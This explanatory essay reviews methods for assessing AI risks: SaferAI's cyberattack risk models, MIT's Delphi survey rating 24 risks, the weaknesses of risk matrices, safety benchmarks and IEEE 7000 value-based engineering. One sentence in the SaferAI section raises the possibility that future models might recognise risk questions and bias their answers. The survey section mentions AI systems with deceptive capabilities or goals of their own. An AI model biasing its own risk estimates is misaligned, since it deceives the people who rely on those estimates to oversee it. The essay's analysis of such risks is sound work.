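The modellers measure an AI system's ability with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real security flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The modellers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. They then ask experts questions such as how many attackers there will be if an AI system can do a given task and all the easier ones.

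The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons online and estimated again. The model of ransomware against small firms has ten factors at this level of detail, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with its own range and reasons.

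That took so much work that the human experts covered only this scenario. For the other eight, the modellers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

On the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities differed from the human estimates by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But its figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because an AI system is helping to estimate how dangerous AI systems are. This concern will become more serious if future models can recognise such questions and have some reason to bias their answers.

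The benchmarks are a weak proxy for real attacks, mainly because competition puzzles leave out the people involved, such as a security team that notices something odd and responds. Jackson and colleagues regard benchmark scores as evidence that a capability exists, but as poor evidence of how often anyone will use it or with what result. Murray and colleagues agree that no data link a score to a real change in attacks. They reply that direct experiments, which compare attackers with and without AI, are expensive, sometimes impossible, and limited to existing systems. A benchmark at least lets experts consider a system that could solve tasks no current one can.

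### How the uncertainty multiplies

When uncertain factors are multiplied, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in expected loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is 100 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $20 million a year. Suppose the best guesses with AI are 120 groups, 30 attempts each, a success rate of 8% and damage of $250,000 per success. No factor has doubled, but the expected loss is now $72 million a year, 3.6 times as high.

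These best guesses could easily be wrong. Suppose that for each factor there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between half the best guess and twice the best guess. The effect on the total depends on whether the four errors are related:

| Assumption about the errors | 90% range for the annual loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | $18 million to $288 million | about $103 million |
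| All in the same direction, by the same proportion | $4.5 million to $1.15 billion | about $298 million |

Independent errors partly cancel out, so the total could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. Errors that always go together multiply in full, and the factor becomes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The expected loss is higher than the best guess in both cases, because the loss can exceed $72 million by far more than it can fall short of it. (The figures assume bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale.)

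Murray and colleagues do this calculation by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Each round uses only one expert's ranges, so it never mixes the estimates of an expert who is pessimistic about every factor with those of other experts.

This deals with only some of the dependence. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models treat their factors as independent, and that this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Modelling every connection soon becomes impractical, though, because each pair of factors would need its own estimate, and ten factors have 45 pairs. In the invented example, the choice between the two assumptions nearly triples the expected loss, so it deserves as much attention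 as any single factor.

### What the models found

The modellers compared the risk of cyberattacks without AI help to the risk at two levels of AI ability. One was the best AI available in October 2025, which could complete 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical system that could complete every task in both benchmarks.

The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The hypothetical system raised losses considerably further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Neither more skilled nor less skilled attackers consistently gained more. In the models, criminals did not clearly move from small firms to large ones.

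The seven-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray and colleagues left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. The largest increase with the AI of October 2025 was in email fraud by amateurs. The explanation generated by the language model was that AI can write personalised messages and gather information about victims. That is plausible, but this increase has the least support from the test scores, because neither benchmark tests how well a system can deceive people.

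The expected loss fell in the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. One explanation is that unreliable tools slow skilled attackers down. Murray and colleagues also found a flaw in the estimates. The original ranges included a small chance of very large losses, but the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if the attackers are just as dangerous as before.

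The human experts gave much higher estimates than the language model. For ransomware against small firms, their estimate of the increase was as much as ten times the model's, or more. They also disagreed widely with each other. A minority of very high estimates pulled their average above at least three quarters of the simulated results. One expert's figure for the world with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

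Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps most. These comparisons also require caution because eight of the nine scenarios rely on the language model's estimates.

### Attacks that nobody listed

An attack outside the nine scenarios adds nothing to the estimated loss, however probable it is. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* covers a well-known danger that SaferAI's list omits: programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. Attacks that nobody has imagined are even harder to account for, and Murray and colleagues accept that these would need a different kind of model.

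Searching for scenarios by aspect, as Wisakanto and colleagues do, should leave fewer scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but it can't show that the list of scenarios is complete.

Participants in the workshop concluded that many current models in effect give a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues consider a lower bound good enough for comparing safeguards but not for showing that a system is safe.

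SaferAI's total could be too high or too low, so it can't be treated even as a lower bound. The models assume that every attacker in a scenario has full use of the AI system, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimate, while the missing scenarios lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The modellers made these choices because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and because people still get around the safeguards of the most advanced models. They also suggest adding a fifth factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This would clearly help any company that wants to know what its safeguards achieve.

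### A model with no defined conditions of use

Khlaaf also argues that the overall risk of a general-purpose language model is impossible to assess because the model is not limited to a defined set of operating conditions. Engineers assess an automated car for an operational design domain, the conditions in which it should work properly, because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposes assessing each use of a model separately and specifying the field of application, the users, the people affected and how the system connects to the world.

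*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists anticipating misuse as an unsolved problem. Developers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but the available methods are immature, and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

SaferAI's risk models avoid the difficulty by defining the conditions of the attack instead: the type of criminal, the type of firm and the ability of the AI system. This is enough to calculate the risk of one scenario, but not the risk of the AI system as a whole. Murray and colleagues recognise that a company deciding on a release would want to know the effect on overall cyber risk, which would require many more risk models.

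Khlaaf's remedy of limiting a system to its intended uses works well for a hospital that buys a language model to summarise patients' notes, because the hospital controls how its staff use it. It helps less when a provider offers the same model to the public. Criminals ignore the intended uses, so the limit reduces the risk only as far as the provider can enforce it.

### Checking the estimates against real attacks

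These estimates quickly become outdated. GovAI surveyed security experts and forecasters about AI-enabled worms in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, which is much more capable than earlier models. SaferAI's design partly addresses this problem, because the modellers can use a new AI system's benchmark score to look up the estimate for that level. But once a system can do the benchmark's hardest task, further progress no longer changes the result, and the modellers need a harder benchmark and new estimates.

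The best recent evidence from real attackers comes from Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic classified their activities with the same MITRE catalogue that SaferAI used and found that, together, these users had used AI for all 14 of the attacker objectives in it. This supports the assumption that AI can affect every step of an attack. It doesn't test the estimated losses, because a ban shows what someone was trying to do, not how often they succeeded or what it cost the victims. Anthropic also chose accounts it had enough detail about, so they may not be typical.

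Better records would help, but it is becoming harder to measure what AI adds by comparing attacks that use it with attacks that don't. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as AI spreads into ordinary criminal work, often in ways that investigators can't see. Risk models of catastrophic attacks are even harder to test, because they are meant to help prevent the events that would test them.

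The modellers reply that a wrong number is still useful if people can see where it came from. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* compares the work to the 1975 reactor study, whose first estimates were also imperfect, and expresses the hope that critics will dispute specific figures. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the total loss differs between models but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, a company can act on that result.

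This is a good argument for using the models to choose between safeguards, but a weaker one for using them to decide whether to release an AI system. Touzet and colleagues propose that regulators compare such estimates with a limit on acceptable risk, as they do in other dangerous industries. But human and simulated experts' estimates for the same scenario can differ by a factor of ten or more, so a system could pass or fail such a test depending on whom the modellers asked.

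## An expert survey that rated 24 AI risks by severity and likelihood

Each of SaferAI's human experts had to make 50 estimates for one kind of cyberattack. A government that wants to compare cyberattacks with job losses, propaganda and breaches of privacy can't work at that level of detail for every risk. It takes less work to ask many experts to rate each risk on a common scale.

The largest exercise of this kind comes from the AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which publishes the ratings as an interactive chart. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains how the ratings were obtained and what the experts disagreed about.

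### Who took part and what they rated

The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Among those who named their employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies that develop the most advanced AI. About 79% were from Europe or North America.

The experts rated 24 categories of risk, which MIT researchers had distilled from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier lists. The categories range from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people qualified to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 qualified to rate environmental harm.

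The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each level of harm was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* defines the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

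| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse |
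| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the expert used the highest level that applied.

The experts rated the risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they thought specific figures, such as a share of national income, would sway the answers. The drawback is that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

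The chart reduces each set of points to two numbers. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20% of the points on negligible harm, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic. Its expected severity is the average level, found by multiplying the number of each level by its share of the points and adding the results:

0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

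The other axis shows its likelihood, which is the chance of substantial harm or worse: 30% + 15% + 5% = 50%. Multiplying the two numbers, as the chart's title suggests, would count the probabilities twice, because expected severity already includes them.

### Which risks came highest

These five risks had the highest expected severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Expected severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
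|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" is the pressure competition puts on companies and countries to release unsafe systems.

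The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The probabilities of catastrophe are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. These intervals measure uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates varied much more.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, to 10% or less, so the priorities depend partly on which scenario the experts were considering.

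Overreliance on AI ranked near the bottom by severity, at 20th, but came 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may care about something the severity scale doesn't capture, or that risks outside a person's own field may seem more prominent. The welfare of AI systems also received low ratings, but the scale had no column for harm to an AI system, and several experts said they hadn't known how to answer. The researchers therefore left it out of their charts and warned against taking the low ratings to mean the issue is unimportant.

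### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means

The phrase suggests a 10% chance of a million deaths, but an expert could also have been thinking of a $100 billion loss, which over five years is $20 billion a year worldwide. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a trial run because some risks already cause larger losses in a single year. The new threshold equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The severity table by Wisakanto and colleagues implies $10 million per death at its lower levels, a hundred times as much. A risk can therefore qualify as "catastrophic" far more easily through financial loss than through physical harm, and the published average doesn't show which the experts had in mind.

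The estimates for the 18 risks do not determine the overall chance of catastrophe, because the survey did not collect joint probabilities and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were all aspects of the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk.

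The panel may also be too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each rated the risks in which they specialise. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record. They reply that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking but not of the percentages, because if every expert overestimates by the same factor, the order is unchanged but the 10% figure is too high.

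### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed that substantial harm was likely but disagreed sharply about catastrophe. They disagreed most about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. Some commented that an AI system with its own goals could become catastrophic quickly, while others thought current systems had no goals at all. More discussion is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because there are no past cases to count.

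Other differences came from the question itself. One expert asked whether "harm" meant all harm involving AI, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function for some groups of patients. As a result, they miss out on transplants, and some die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, abandoning the formula might not save them. Two experts who agreed on the facts could therefore choose different levels if one counted all the deaths and the other counted only the extra deaths.

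### Why arithmetic on levels goes wrong

Expected severity treats the five levels as equally spaced, although the upper limits of the first four financial bands rise a hundredfold at each step. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm (level 3), so its expected severity is 3.0. Another has a 90% chance of minor harm (level 2) and a 10% chance of catastrophe (level 5), so its expected severity is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. The first risk ranks higher, but it costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected loss of at least 0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion, a hundred times as much.

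Many organisations collect no probabilities at all. They rate likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 5, and multiply the two ratings. Suppose each step in likelihood is a factor of ten, so that level 4 is a 1 in 10 chance and level 2 is a 1 in 1,000 chance:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (1 in 10) | 3 ($10 million) | 12 | $1 million |
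| B | 2 (1 in 1,000) | 5 ($100 billion) | 10 | $100 million |

Hazard A gets the higher score even though hazard B's expected loss is a hundred times greater. Adding the ratings, as carmakers do under ISO 26262, would tie the two hazards at 7, which is closer to the correct ranking but still doesn't put B first.

Multiplying more ratings together makes the score look more precise than it is. An AI developer might rate each hazard from 1 to 4 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three to get a hazard score from 1 to 64. Only 16 different scores are possible, and hazards that the developer would probably want to handle quite differently can get the same one. A catastrophic hazard that is very unlikely and very hard to detect scores 4 × 1 × 4 = 16, and so does a modest hazard that is very likely and fairly easy to detect (2 × 4 × 2 = 16).

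A risk score also needs a cut-off for how much risk is acceptable, and AI developers have been vague about theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

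The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analyzed the mathematical limits of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

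A matrix with only two levels on each side is enough to show this. Likelihood counts as high above 50%, and severity counts as high above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A hazard that is low on both gets a "low" rating, and one that is high on only one gets "medium":

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |
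| In between | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| Rare and serious | 5% | 70 | 3.5 | Medium |

The hazard in the middle is four times as large as either of the others but gets the lowest rating. A manager who used this matrix to choose between it and one of the others would always choose wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. AI systems often have both frequent, mild hazards and rare, serious ones.

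Cox also argued that a matrix can't show where to spend money, because it leaves out what each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes. The MIT survey has the same gap, since Saeri and colleagues asked how dangerous each risk was, but not which measures would work or what they would cost. Money may be better spent on a moderate risk with a cheap remedy than on a catastrophic one that nobody knows how to reduce.

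The survey avoids the worst arithmetic problems because its experts gave probabilities instead of likelihood levels. Readers who distrust the average severity level can compare the probabilities of catastrophe instead. For example, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics rank equally on average severity, but the panel's estimated probability of catastrophe was about five percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities.

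### How little routine testing supplies

Experts have to guess partly because most safety benchmarks for AI systems don't measure how severe a failure is. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail proportion, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. If one model fails 2% of a test by being rude and another fails 2% by explaining how to make a nerve agent, a pass-or-fail benchmark gives them the same score.

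The pass rate isn't a likelihood either, since it depends on which questions the testers chose. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often real users make such requests. They tried this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. These refusal rates are close, but requests involving hate or toxicity are almost three times as common in real conversations. The estimated rate of harmful answers is about 11 per million queries for self-harm (0.022 × 0.0005) and about 69 per million for hate and toxicity (0.049 × 0.0014).

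That sixfold difference is useful, but it only measures how often bad answers occur. A risk assessor also needs to know how often such an answer hurts somebody, and how badly. As Yu and colleagues note, halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it causes. Most of the benchmarks also use fixed triggers to test for problems researchers already know about, and only about a third list the risks they leave out.

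### Ranking harms from incident records

Records of real incidents can also help rank AI risks. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a measure that ranks kinds of harm by the severity of past AI incidents. The measure uses only the order of the severity levels, so nobody has to decide how many times worse "severe" is than "moderate". In the paper's tests, political and physical harms ranked as the most urgent.

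The order of the severity levels is sometimes enough to show which type of harm is worse on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of incidents with physical harm are at least moderate and 30% are severe, while for financial harm the figures are 40% and 10%. Physical incidents are then worse on average whatever values one gives the levels, as long as higher levels get higher values. But if financial harm had a larger share of severe incidents than physical harm, and still a smaller share that were at least moderate, the answer would depend on how much worse "severe" is than the lower levels.

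An incident-based ranking avoids false precision and uses real events, but it loses most of the information about likelihood. Incident databases depend on what journalists and victims report, and they rarely record how many people used the system without trouble. A rise in reports may only mean that more people use AI or that newspapers have become more interested in it. The databases also omit catastrophes that have never happened, which dominate the MIT experts' list. The two methods are therefore better used to check each other than to replace each other.

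### One score for many people

A more basic objection applies to every method that ends in a single score, even when the arithmetic is good. Two risks with equal scores can fall on different people, who may or may not have agreed to them. For example, an investment app might lose its customers $1 million a year through bad advice, and a benefits program might wrongly withhold $1 million a year from people who need it for rent. The expected harm in dollars is the same, but the app's customers chose to use it and can leave. The claimants can't, and many won't know that a program made the decision.

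The MIT survey partly addresses this objection because its experts rated separately who is vulnerable to the risks and who is responsible for reducing them. They rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but as no more than moderately responsible for reducing them. They put the main responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

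A sector's priorities can differ considerably from the overall ranking. Overreliance ranks 20th of the 24 risks overall, but the experts considered health care highly vulnerable to it, as well as to discrimination and loss of privacy. A hospital that followed the overall ranking would start with dangerous capabilities and the race between AI companies, which it can do very little about.

Even so, the groups are broad. "Affected stakeholders" includes job applicants, benefit claimants and anyone else subject to an AI decision, and nobody asked these people whether they accepted the risk. One expert remarked that a bank is highly vulnerable to bias in its own AI system, but that a person who is denied a loan is more vulnerable and isn't a user of the system.

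The reply to the objection is that organisations have to set priorities somehow. Saeri and colleagues cite the risk management framework in which NIST, the American standards agency, tells organisations to triage because their resources are limited. A regulator with ten inspectors and 24 risks will neglect some of them with or without a ranking, and an explicit ranking at least gives critics something to dispute. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the survey's researchers, as saying that the listed risks are not certain to happen but are those that experts think are "worth paying attention to now".

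The survey is good enough to divide risks roughly into those that need close study soon and those that can wait, and to show which risks each sector should examine most closely. It can't support a decision about a particular AI system, because the panel didn't rate any, and it contains no rule for when a system should be stopped. Saeri and colleagues use a 10% chance of catastrophe only as a reference point for comparing risks, although they add that it would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

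Regulators can also set priorities without a single number. They can separately record a risk's severity, its likelihood, who is exposed and how free those people are to refuse, then debate how to rank the risks. European rights assessments likewise keep their ratings separate. This is slower, and two regulators may rank the risks differently from the same information. But a panel of experts cannot decide for people whether they accept a risk.

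## The IEEE 7000 standard and an experiment on finding values at risk

The experts in the MIT survey rated risks from a list that researchers had already drawn up. A team that wants to know how a new system could affect people's values usually has to make its own list. In 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional association, published a procedure for this as IEEE 7000. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) is the international edition. The standard sets out steps for finding the values at stake in a particular system and turning them into requirements that engineers can implement, a method known as value-based engineering.

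The main forerunner of IEEE 7000 is value sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s. Designers using it study what a technology's users and other affected people value, work out what those values mean in the situation, and adapt the technology to them. They have applied it in more than 200 case studies. Critics objected that it had no way to tell a moral value from a preference. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, add that it never gave companies a strict sequence of steps. IEEE 7000 adds questions from moral philosophy and a documented route from each value to a technical requirement.

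The fullest accounts of the standard come from Sarah Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the group that wrote it. An earlier paper, Spiekermann and Winkler's *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), illustrates the steps with a telemedicine start-up.

### Describing the system and the people it affects

The team first describes what the system will do, where people will use it and which other companies it depends on. The start-up planned to let patients talk by video to a general practitioner, who would then refer them to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. Another company would supply the video software, and a cloud provider would store the health records. Spiekermann and Winkler want the analysis to include such suppliers, because a leak at the cloud provider would hurt patients as much as a leak at the start-up. They admit that a company with a budget for five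 people has little power to inspect a large supplier.

Next the team lists the people who will use the system and anyone else it will affect. The start-up's list had 20 groups, including students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors who had not yet earned a reputation.

Spiekermann and Winkler advise against starting from a published list of values, because it can steer people towards whatever is on it. They describe students in Vienna who examined a system for tracking customers in a fashion shop for older people. Students who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Others skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to customers, and concluded that helpfulness mattered most, such as finding a sales assistant quickly. Because the second group both skipped the list and visited the shop,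 the example can't show which of these led to the different conclusion.

### Three questions about values

The team and representatives of the affected groups then answer three questions, each from a different tradition in moral philosophy. These are simplified versions, with answers from students who tried them out:

| Tradition | Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences | Who would benefit or suffer if many people used the system? | A food-delivery app reduces human contact |
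| Virtue ethics, which is about good character | How would long use change people's character? | A child who always has a digital companion becomes less brave without it |
| Duty ethics, which is about principles that everyone should follow | Which of your own principles would the system support or undermine? | A telemedicine platform affects equality |

Where the local culture has an ethical tradition of its own, the team can add a fourth question based on it.

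The start-up's business plan had mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The three questions produced 467 possible effects on values, 253 of them good and 214 bad. Doctors who rated each other might become competitive and dishonest, for example, and patients might find it easier to lie to a doctor on a screen.

Sorting these answers took several days and reduced them to 14 "core values", each with a set of concrete "value qualities" that support or undermine it. Equality had four: whether poor and uninsured people could use the service, whether it would shut out people without a computer, whether the recommended specialists would agree to treat the patients sent to them, and whether doctors would take less care over patients they knew were uninsured.

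The people consulted rarely think of everything, so the team completes each set from the law and the philosophical literature. On privacy, those consulted had mentioned control over health data, security and anonymity. The team added further points from EU data protection law, such as a patient's ability to take their data elsewhere.

### From ranked values to requirements

Next, company leaders and stakeholder representatives rank the core values using the standard's seven criteria. These include whether the system is good for society, whether the company avoids treating people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept personal responsibility for the ranking. The ranking must also stay within the limits set by laws and human rights agreements. In the fashion shop, a team might rank helpfulness above privacy because the customers do, but it would still have to comply with data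 protection law.

Spiekermann and Winkler follow the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values have a natural order, so they don't regard this ranking as a trade-off. On this view, respect between doctors ranks above efficiency because one can always ask what efficiency is good for. This reasoning is less helpful when both values are worth having for their own sake. The researchers advised the start-up to put knowledge first and become a platform where doctors help each other with difficult cases. Its chief executive put equality first and planned a help desk that would refer any patient to a good specialist. Both priorities are defensible, and they would lead to different products.

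For each value quality, the team writes one or more "ethical value requirements". If the core value is privacy and the quality is informed consent, the requirements might be that users can easily refuse and that a layperson can understand the explanation. Where possible, the team adds a threshold so that someone can later test whether the system meets it. The team records all of this in a register, along with the value each requirement comes from and who approved it.

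Many requirements have nothing to do with software. For example, a help button in the fashion shop's app is useless unless the shop employs enough staff to respond when customers press it.

### Where risk analysis returns

Once the requirements exist, engineers ask what could stop the system from meeting each one. If patients' records must remain confidential, for example, the threats might include a break-in at the cloud provider or an employee who looks at records out of curiosity. The team then chooses a safeguard against each threat.

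If a failure could endanger someone's health or break an important law, the team also assesses how bad the consequences would be for each group and how likely the threats are, chooses stronger safeguards where needed, and records the residual risk. The team assesses severity and likelihood only after it has decided what to protect. In their 2020 paper, Spiekermann and Winkler considered it enough to judge whether a threat was realistic, since nobody can calculate the probability of many human and social harms.

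This partly answers Khlaaf's objection that meeting requirements doesn't make a system safe, because the engineers must look for ways each requirement could fail. But it doesn't cover harms that nobody has connected with a value.

A team can also conclude that the company should not build the system. The 2020 paper treats this option as essential to the method, but no threshold makes it mandatory, and the company's own leaders decide. The standard is voluntary, and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) warns that because nobody can enforce voluntary frameworks, they may do little about large-scale risks.

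### Testing the three questions

The best evidence that the questions help people notice problems comes from Bednar and Spiekermann's *The Power of Ethics* (2023). They asked 71 master's students in information systems to plan one of three products. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers who deliver restaurant food, and 24 on an imaginary smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine. The other 35 worked in 18 teams on the telemedicine service, which its chief executive presented to them. Each team, and each student working alone, produced one set of ideas, for a total of 54.

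Every student planned the product twice. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, they wrote a product roadmap, a plan of future features based on new technology, competitors and what users seem to need. The second task came several weeks later, after six hours of lectures on the three ethical theories. The students answered the three questions in the order of the table above and suggested how the design could take account of each value.

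Coders sorted more than 2,000 ideas into categories and counted those that named or implied a value. If a student repeated an idea from the roadmap, it counted only for the roadmap. The averages were:

| Measure | Product roadmap | Ethical questions (new ideas only) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Harmful effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Affected groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Kinds of value covered, such as social or economic | 2.1 | 4.3 |
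| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The ethical questions produced more than three times as many ideas about values, with about five times as many for the courier app and two to three times as many for telemedicine. All the differences were statistically significant, but Bednar and Spiekermann advise caution because every student did the tasks in the same order.

Answering three questions gives people more chances to come up with ideas than writing one roadmap. This can't fully explain the difference, because the utilitarian question alone produced 9.3 new ideas about values, compared with 5.9 for virtue ethics and 2.5 for duty ethics. But the students also knew the product better by the second task and had just spent six hours learning to look for values.

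The originality scores are harder to trust. An idea scores higher when fewer other people had it. A score of 0.30 means that, on average, 70% of the participants working on that product mentioned the idea. Common ideas such as IT security often appeared in the roadmaps, so they no longer counted when students repeated them under the ethical questions. Removing these common ideas from the second list makes it look more original, regardless of what the questions contributed.

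### The missing comparison with hazard analysis

None of the roadmaps listed any harmful effects, but participants were asked about harms only in the ethical task. A roadmap is a plan for selling and improving a product. The result is a good reason not to rely on roadmaps to reveal risks. It is not evidence that the ethical questions find more harms than a hazard analysis, in which engineers look for harm from the start.

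Citing an earlier version of the study, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) write that value-based engineering detects ten times more harm to values than ordinary development. The published averages are ten and zero, so no ratio can be calculated from them. Ordinary development also often includes safety and security reviews, not just a roadmap.

A fairer experiment would have one team assess the same teddy bear using hazard analysis and another using the three questions. A third team could answer only "What could go wrong, and for whom?", to show whether the philosophy behind the three questions adds anything. The hazard analysts would probably think of overheating batteries and loose parts, but they might well miss effects on the child's courage, which fall outside Guide 51's definition of harm.

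The study also counted ideas without assessing how serious or plausible they were. The students listed 541 harmful effects, and a team guarding against all of them might have less time for the few that mattered. Bednar and Spiekermann chose to count because every idea about a value could be relevant later in the design. That is reasonable for a study of creativity, but a risk assessor also needs to know which concerns are false alarms.

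Researchers can test the students' ideas by comparing them with what happens later. For example, Foodora, the delivery company on which the courier case was based, drew criticism for low pay and tough policies towards its riders, so a researcher could check how many students had foreseen this.

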